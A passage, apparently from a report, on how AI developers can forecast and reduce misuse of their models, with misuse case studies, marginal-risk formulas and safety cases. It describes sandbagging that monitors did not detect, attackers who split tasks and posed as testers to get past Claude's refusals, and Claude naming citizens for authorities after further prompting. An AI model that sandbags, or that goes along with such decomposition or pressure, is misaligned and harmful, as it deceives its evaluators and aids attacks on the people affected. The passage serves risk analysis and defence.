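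An estimate of the worst case also goes out of date, because other people will find better ways to adapt a published model and the open models it is compared with will improve. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI planned to test Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot. According to AISI, open models had trailed the best closed ones in cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025. A maker releasing weights now would need to compare its model with the open models of late 2026, which would make the marginal risk look smaller even if the model itself were more dangerous.

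Maintainers of small components could use this method with little effort. The members of the deepfake project, for example, disagreed about a pornography filter. They could have timed a few volunteers, some of them programmers, as they tried to remove a trial version. If the beginners had given up, the filter would have been worth having even though experts could remove it.

### Predicting a model before training it

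All these tests need a trained model, but a developer chooses the training data and model size before training. At that stage, the developer can only extrapolate from smaller or earlier models.

Developers can predict some measures of a large model's performance well from smaller models. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final training error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning task in the report, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Training error measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a formula for converting it into the number of novices who would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

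Estimates of how fast models are improving can go out of date within months, as AISI's measurements show. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. They did so well on AISI's longest tasks that the tests could barely measure them, so it is unclear whether progress has permanently sped up.

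A developer can be surprised even by a model it is already building. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. It strengthened its protections and released the model within a month. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first one it tested, so a single early test can be out of date before release.

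Predicting how much people will gain is harder still. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit that did not appear, even though the models largely existed already.

Makers can test some design decisions on a small scale, for instance by training small models with and without a type of data. They should not assume that a precaution works. OpenAI, for example, roughly halved the material in several biology datasets for its open model. After similar further training, the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction. The comparison provides no evidence that the precaution helped, though halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing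 it, and the two models differed in other ways.

Since a maker can't reliably forecast a model's capabilities, it can decide before training what it will do at each level of capability, such as keeping the weights private if the model passes a certain test. That decision is easier to make honestly before the maker has spent money on training. It also requires a test that measures how much the model would help a misuser.

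### When the proxy differs from the harm

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every test relies on a proxy, which can overstate or understate how much a model helps. Anthropic has used an automated test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. In its September system card, the company says the scoring may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

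Testing steps separately can also mislead about the whole task. A misuser who is good at nine steps out of ten still fails if nobody can help with the tenth, so a model that helps only with that step may matter more than one that speeds up the rest. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot too small for statistical conclusions, similarly argues that researchers should focus more on how a model helps and less on whether a difference is statistically significant. Its researchers watched people work and found several points where controls might hinder misuse without getting in honest users' way. Knowing those points can be more useful to a component's designer than a single ratio.

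Testing one model at a time leaves another gap, because misusers can combine models that each look safe alone.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also reliable only if the model performs as well as it would for a real user. Bengio and colleagues warned in their international report of February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole inflates a model's score. If a model instead performs worse because it detects signs of a test, its score may be too low, and its makers could then unknowingly release a dangerous capability.

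Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, even though monitors were reading its written reasoning. This does not mean that Astra held back in its own safety tests. Anthropic saw a milder problem in Mythos 5.1. Even a version trained to be helpful, with its safeguards removed, occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did poorly on them. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

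Training a model further on the task itself, as Wallace and colleagues did with their open model, may bring out ability that it did not show at first. This costs far more than asking the model questions, and few makers have OpenAI's equipment. For everyone else, a high score that holds up when checked for loopholes is a good reason to add safeguards, but a low score is a much weaker reason to leave them out if the model can recognise a test.

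## Misuse observed in deployed systems

Tests before release rely on harmless stand-ins for misuse. After release, some people use the component to do harm, and some of those cases become public. Makers can compare these cases with earlier predictions to judge what they could have foreseen, as long as they allow for the cases that nobody records.

### Who sees what

Companies that host their own models can observe misuse most closely because they can read what suspicious customers asked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in detail operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't tell from them which misuse is most common. The company also sees only the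 use of its own models.

Incident databases cover every maker, but an entry can be misleading even when the incident is real. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is an AI-written entry in one such database. It reports about three million "non-consensual" images, but the underlying estimate included pictures of people in swimwear and did not establish whether anyone had consented. The entry also counts as one incident, just as a single fake photograph would.

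Police forces usually classify a crime by the offence, such as fraud or blackmail, so it is seldom possible to tell from their figures whether the offender used AI. Hotlines do record whether AI was involved, but their totals can be misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child abuse material, received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. According to Bloomberg, most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while checking its AI training data. The rise is therefore mostly the result of one company searching its own data, and offenders' behaviour may have changed much less.

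*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, analysed 191 cases reported by news outlets, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a model's ordinary abilities instead of attacking the model itself, and most cases required little technical skill. The most common aims were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their data are biased towards sensational cases, such as a worker sending $25 million to fraudsters after a fake video call. Harassment accounted for only about 6% of cases, but it may be undercounted because victims, such as a teenager who finds a fake nude of herself, might not tell anyone.

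Outsiders can also search for the results of misuse. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 were roughly one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes still online. Another 22 had pages showing their biography or portrait next to a link to an app for making such images. Some of the remaining traces may come from websites that used a politician's name only to attract visitors. The audit could not find images that people made and shared privately.

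Hardly anyone sees what people do with open weights on their own machines. Anthropic banned a user who had built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped his design work but not the platform, because it runs on local models. Anthropic learned of those models only because he also used Claude. Someone who works entirely with a downloaded model normally won't appear in these records unless a victim or a journalist finds the result. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

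### What OpenAI expected and what it met

OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had built its rules and monitoring around the misuses it expected, such as misleading political content and malicious software. Over the next two years, it stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

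OpenAI says it either hadn't anticipated these misuses or hadn't expected them to be so common, but it doesn't specify which was true of each. Spam was probably in the second group, since the company had listed it among the likely misuses of GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can therefore identify the likely misuses correctly and still assign most of its staff to the wrong one.

OpenAI also guessed wrong about how propagandists would work. Earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so the company limited the length of the text its models produced. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Because it hosted the models, it could study how customers used them and change its rules.

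### Predictions from 2018 to 2023

Several well-known forecasts predate most of these systems. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, looked about five years ahead and expected automated hacking, convincing fake audio and video, surveillance of dissidents and attacks by drone swarms. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, asked experts to rank 20 possible crimes, and the experts placed impersonation by fake audio or video among the most worrying. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, thought language models would make propaganda cheaper and help firms that sell it as a service. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, included help with acquiring weapons among the abilities developers should test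 for.

People began posting sexual deepfakes in late 2017, so identifying this misuse hardly required a forecast. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found that 96% of the deepfake videos they located online were pornographic.

The table compares these expectations with later reports. Nobody knows how often each kind of misuse occurs, so "common" means that reports describe several unrelated people or groups doing it.

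| Misuse | Who expected it | What later reports describe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | Brundage and colleagues, Caldwell and colleagues | Fake relatives, colleagues and celebrities | Foreseen and common |
| Sexual fakes of real people | Already widespread by 2019 | Images made with Grok, fakes of members of parliament | Foreseen and common |
| Propaganda through fake accounts and news sites | Brundage and colleagues, Goldstein and colleagues | Operations aimed at Malaysia, Bangladesh, Congo and elsewhere | Foreseen and common |
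| Surveillance of dissidents | Brundage and colleagues | Systems and dossiers for users in China, Iran and Mali | Foreseen and common |
| Hacking in which software does most of the work | Brundage and colleagues | One campaign disclosed in 2025, several unrelated groups by September 2026 | Foreseen, and common since 2026 |
| Help with biological weapons | Shevlane and colleagues | Five cases of worrying research, with no proof of intent to harm | Foreseen but rare so far |
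| Drone swarms built by small groups | Brundage and colleagues | One freelance team in Russia, which tested its software in simulation | Foreseen but rare so far |
| Racist role-play with a language model | Not among OpenAI's main concerns | Enough cases for OpenAI to single it out in 2022 | Not foreseen, at least at that scale |
| Fake recordings of voice actors reading out their own addresses | No known forecast | A few cases, which Marchal and colleagues call seemingly novel | Not foreseen |

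Some of the misuse closely matches earlier predictions. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation service for Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts and offered paid access to it, the kind of operation Goldstein and colleagues had expected. In Bangladesh, one man with 29 Claude accounts produced at least 1,500 false headlines. Anthropic found no evidence that either operation had spread into authentic communities or reached a wide audience, so people foresaw the activity more clearly than its effect.

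The table still makes foresight look better than it was. A prediction as broad as "people will use AI for propaganda" was almost certain to match something. None of these forecasts gave a probability that could be scored, and the well-known ones may be well known partly because they turned out to be right. Monitoring is also less likely to catch misuse that fits no existing category. OpenAI first looked for what it expected, and Anthropic arranges its report by areas of harm that people had worried about for years. Unforeseen misuse is therefore probably more common than the last two rows suggest.

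The timing of misuse was harder to predict than its form. The five-year period in Brundage and colleagues' forecast ended in 2023, but it was late 2025 before Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that a model had largely carried out. A maker who checked the forecast in 2023 might have dismissed a danger that was about two years away.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly.

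According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, an investigation in May 2025 found that Grok was granting requests to remove women's clothes and publishing the results. It then began to refuse such requests. In August xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Ten days later, 15 organisations asked American authorities to investigate. In their request, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), they noted that the setting did not yet work on photographs that users uploaded, but warned that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

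At the end of 2025, X introduced a new image-editing tool. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

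The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, from which it calculated a total of about 23,000. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate measures the number of victims, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist. But even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real women who had not consented, Grok would have produced 180,000 such images in nine days.

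On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in an earlier sample to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own app and website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that users later got past the filters with indirect descriptions, although researchers thought the filters had reduced new fakes of this kind.

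X's safety account had at first stressed that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, but regulators also looked at the company. In January, Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has.

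xAI had every opportunity to foresee this misuse. Its product had already been misused in the same way, and outside groups had described what would follow from removing one limit. The details were slightly different, since they were writing about a video setting and the flood of images came from a photo editor. But a maker doesn't need to know which feature people will misuse in order to test every feature that accepts a photograph of a real person. The company could also act, since its restrictions on X took effect within about two weeks. Outsiders don't know what xAI tested before the release or why it went ahead. The company did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

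### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

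The operators built a system that gave Claude one small technical task at a time, so each task looked legitimate by itself. They also claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. People still chose the targets and approved each major step, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. The percentage describes how the work was divided, not how much of the skill the model supplied.

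Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its findings.

Anthropic had expected models to become better at such work but says the speed of the change stood out. Unlike xAI with the photo editor, it had trained its model to refuse harmful requests and had staff looking for misuse. The training failed because the operators hid their purpose, and monitoring detected them only after some intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

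Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks, though its 2026 report includes such traces for many cases. Anthropic also could not see what the group did with other companies' models. By September 2026 the company reported that every class of attacker it had investigated worked in a similar way, partly because anyone can now download software that coordinates the steps.

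### A model in a military targeting system

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Maven reportedly included Claude at the time. This is a contested use and not misuse in the ordinary sense. If old information led the military to attack a school by mistake, the deaths were also the result of an error. Nobody has publicly established what part software played, and the accounts differ:

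- Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

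Amodei's answer is plausible. Anthropic supplied Palantir, which supplied the military, and militaries have strong reasons not to share the details of a strike with suppliers. The answer also suits a company that would prefer not to be connected with the deaths. The public record does not show whether Anthropic asked for more information or could have insisted on it.

In the threat report, by contrast, Anthropic could describe how a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask why the test seemed to have failed. It could do so because the group had ordinary accounts, which investigators could examine. A company may therefore know more about a forbidden user than about a lawful customer whose use can kill far more people. Amodei could easily have foreseen that a targeting system would sometimes contribute to a terrible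 mistake. Finding out whether it had would have required access to records or a duty to report incidents. The companies and the military would have had to agree on that before the model went into the system.

### Not foreseeing, not acting and acting without effect

When a system is put to a harmful use after release, its maker may never have thought of that use, may have known of it and done little, or may have taken precautions that failed. These cases need different remedies, although people often describe them all as failures of foresight.

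The developers most likely did not foresee the racist role-play that surprised OpenAI, or the recordings of voice actors giving their own addresses. In such cases, the tools for imagining harm could help, as could a small first release that someone monitors. OpenAI did begin with a small group of users, but at first it was monitoring for other things.

Grok's photo editor is the clearest case of a company failing to act on a harm it knew about. xAI had already seen this misuse, and outside groups had described it again, so a longer list of possible harms would have made no difference. The company changed its conduct because of an outcry from victims and regulators. The leaders of the open-source deepfake project believed that no safeguard would work in open code, but xAI could not use that excuse because it controlled its own servers. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms and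 website hosts, as well as model makers, to have duties that apply before harm occurs.

Precautions can also fail partly, which makes them harder to judge. Anthropic gives several examples:

- Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into small pieces.
- Claude refused to write a police report on people likely to cause unrest in China. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".
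- A researcher planning risky work on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the help he got was mostly clerical.
- A service that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban. It later sent sensitive questions to other companies' models, which were less likely to refuse.

The bird-flu filters appear to have had some effect, although the evidence is the company's own judgement. The ban on the virologists' service had much less effect, because its users could get answers elsewhere. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Investigators have to find out what the person eventually obtained from any model, and they can rarely follow someone who switches to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

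Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company ignored a risk or took precautions that failed. xAI might have tested the photo editor against requests to undress people and wrongly believed that its filters would block them. A dated record of what the company expected, tested and decided before release could settle the question. Without one, outsiders have to judge from earlier incidents, public warnings and how quickly the company fixed the problem. In Grok's case, all of these count against xAI.

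## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate and a design decision

Capability tests, incident reports and lists of imagined misuses each provide only part of the evidence a maker needs. A listening test can show that a voice cloner fools people, but not how many fraudsters would use it. Incident reports can confirm that fraudsters use such tools without showing whether a new cloner would help them more than the ones they already have. To choose a design, the maker has to combine this evidence into an estimate of marginal risk, then ask which changes would prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks.

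### A formula for marginal risk

For one threat model, a maker can estimate the harm its component would add in a year like this:

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H + M × p₁ × H − D

- N is the number of attempts people would make anyway.
- p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with existing tools, and p₁ is the chance once the component is also available.
- H is the average harm from a successful attempt.
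- M is the number of new attempts, by people who would not have tried without the component.
- D is the harm that defenders can prevent only because they have the component.

New attempts need their own term because none of their harm would have happened without the component, so their full chance of success counts. The maker repeats the calculation for each threat model and adds the results.

Suppose the voice-cloning team applies this to fraudsters who pose as relatives. The numbers below are invented. In one column the existing tools are poor, and in the other a good free cloner is already available.

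| Input | Poor substitutes | Good free substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts anyway (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Success with existing tools (p₀) | 1% | 2.8% |
| Success with the component (p₁) | 3% | 3% |
| Harm per success (H) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| New attempts (M) | 5,000 | 300 |
| Harm prevented by defenders (D) | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| **Added harm per year** | **$1,200,000** | **$106,000** |

With poor substitutes, the component adds $800,000 in fraud losses through existing attempts and $600,000 through new ones, while defenders use it to prevent $200,000, for a net increase of $1.2 million. A good substitute shrinks that total by 91%, because fraudsters already succeed nearly as often without the component and most people whom easy cloning would draw into fraud have already started. The defensive benefit also shrinks, because researchers who build detectors could use the substitute instead.

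The input with the widest plausible range matters most. The team's listening tests might narrow p₁ to between 2% and 4%, which puts the added harm in the first column between $600,000 and $1.8 million. The team knows much less about the number of new attempts. If it could be anywhere from 500 to 50,000, the added harm could be anywhere from $660,000 to $6.6 million, and further listening tests would not narrow that range.

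The risk estimate can change the design. Suppose the team could host the cloner and make each speaker read out a random sentence, and that this would stop 80% of the fraudsters from using it. The check would prevent about $1.1 million of harm a year if the substitutes for the cloner were poor, but only $93,000 if there were a good one. If it cost honest users $300,000 a year in time and lost use, it would be worth adding only if the substitutes were poor. The team should still look at who bears that cost, especially patients who have already lost their voices and couldn't read the sentence aloud.

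### How researchers have estimated the inputs

Nobody has enough records of attempted misuse to estimate the formula's terms by counting. Most published risk models therefore rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, creating malicious software. They told security experts that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without a language model. They then showed them five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a language model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

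The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The pilot shows how to turn a test score into a probability, but its estimates are weak evidence. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise, including discussion.

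*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

1. They divided each attack into four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
2. They estimated these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports and past cases. A specialist checked each set.
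3. They asked experts what the inputs would be if attackers had a model that could solve test exercises of a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers at a workshop and estimated again.
4. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range for yearly damage instead of a single figure.

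Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work, because a single scenario could require 50 from each person. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed from theirs by more than a factor of ten. This is a good reason to distrust the model's totals for the eight scenarios that human experts didn't estimate.

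The results suggested that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the way Claude set its ranges, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, since they were estimated for a model that can solve 55% of the Cybench exercises, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

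The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the disagreement also reflects the difficulty that the voice-cloning team has in estimating new attempts. Makers put most of their testing effort into the chance that an attempt succeeds, although the larger uncertainty is often about how many people will try.

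A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that the inputs to such models affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more people will attempt it, and defenders losing a lot of money will improve their defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model defenders' reactions in similar detail. A maker can partly account for this by changing several inputs together, for example by assuming that banks start calling customers back once voice fraud doubles.

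### Estimates of very rare harms

Biological attacks are so rare that even the baseline is largely guesswork. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attempts by individuals or very small groups to start an epidemic. Its six inputs include how many people have the skills, how many of them would try and how many the authorities would stop. Righetti then considered a scenario in which a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps with planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and made their own estimates.

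The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters a similar question. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their forecasts for 2028, with and without certain AI capabilities. The table gives median or central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets where the sources report them.

| Estimate | Chance per year without the capability | Chance per year with it |
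|---|---|---|
| Righetti: epidemic from an attack by a lone actor | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers: the same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Institute's experts: human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Righetti's central estimate implies about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This is an average over many years, most with no additional deaths and a few with a catastrophe. The estimate is also conditional on a result that Hong and colleagues did not find in their laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, so it does not describe the risk from those models.

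The median forecasts agree more closely than the individual forecasts do. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after that trial. Their initial median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 who later learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

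Expertise in the subject did not help much in predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with language models to succeed and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only about 5% did. The forecasters would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a later trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, so they did not assume that risk rises in proportion to skill.

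*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula much like the one above to compare AI companies' safety thresholds, but concludes that the evidence on biology is too thin to put numbers into it. The paper does apply the formula to cyberattacks, with illustrative figures, though the baseline is uncertain even there. It uses an estimate of $500 billion in global damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas the losses people reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

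Ranges this wide can't show that a risk is acceptable. They are more useful for comparing two designs, because many of the unknown inputs are the same for both. If the voice-cloning team has overestimated the number of fraudsters tenfold, it has overestimated the harm from both versions of its cloner, and the version with the check is still safer. The error matters when the team decides whether the extra safety justifies the check's drawbacks.

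### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help a misuser cause severe harm. In the other kind, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that safeguards prevent misusers from getting that help.

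An inability case is simpler. It still holds if the weights become public, provided the developer has also tested what the model could do after others modify it, as OpenAI did before releasing its open model. But the case depends on tests that would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one, which is harder to guarantee when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the other kind for an imaginary company that hosts its model. The misuser in its threat model is a novice with less than $30,000.

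1. The company estimates the existing risk from how long a novice would need to cause the harm without the model, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long.
2. It estimates how much time the model would save them if it had no safeguards.
3. It pays a team of testers to try to get past the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. A separate test measures how much time a banned user would need to regain access.
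4. It adds this time back. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model saves, most novices gain nothing from it.
5. It compares the remaining added risk with a limit that it set beforehand, and keeps testing after release. If the estimate approaches the limit, the company repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a fixed time, such as a month.

This method gives credit to imperfect safeguards because it measures a safeguard by the effort it demands from misusers. It also commits the company to act when the evidence changes. However, the case holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the misusers and the company can respond within a month. It covers novices but not states or skilled groups, and it can't apply to models whose weights have been published.

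A safety case can also look stronger than it is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The claims usually aren't independent. A company that chose its testers badly, for example, has probably misjudged several things at once.

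### What each design choice achieves

A risk estimate or safety case is useful to a designer if it can change a design decision. The main design options differ in whether they still work after the weights are public and in which honest users they affect.

| Choice | Effect once the weights are public | Honest users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Much of it remains | Researchers who work on the excluded subject |
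| Training refusals | It may deter casual misusers | People whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones |
| Hosted release | None | People who need privacy, or a model that nobody can withdraw |
| Staged release | None after the last stage | People in the later stages |
| Vetted access | None | Small organisations and newcomers |

Of the safeguards, filtering training data has the best evidence that its effects last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training on the removed subject, far more than models whose safeguards were added after training. These models are small by current standards, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining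 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training models to become worse at an unwanted subject while they learned everything else. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. For a model with a billion parameters, restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at other text, though less so in larger models. It is still uncertain whether the method works as well on a subject closely tied to useful science.

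Filtering doesn't suit every component. The voice-cloning team can't remove the data on fraud, because fraudsters and game studios want the same ability. OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data for its open model also had no visible effect. A maker who filters should therefore test the result and ask specialists in the excluded subject what they lost.

Refusals are easier to add late in development. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview, reports that OpenAI reduced the model's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but that refusal training also leads models to reject some harmless requests. Refusal training doesn't last well in open models. Clifford cites a study in which researchers reversed it in several of them for less than $200.

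*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open release, offers a test of whether safeguards that experts can remove are still worthwhile. It separates determined misusers from opportunists, who give up if a misuse takes effort. Default safeguards are worthwhile if they prevent more harm among opportunists than they cause by slowing down people who do defensive work. The disagreement about a pornography filter in the open-source deepfake project was about the same trade-off.

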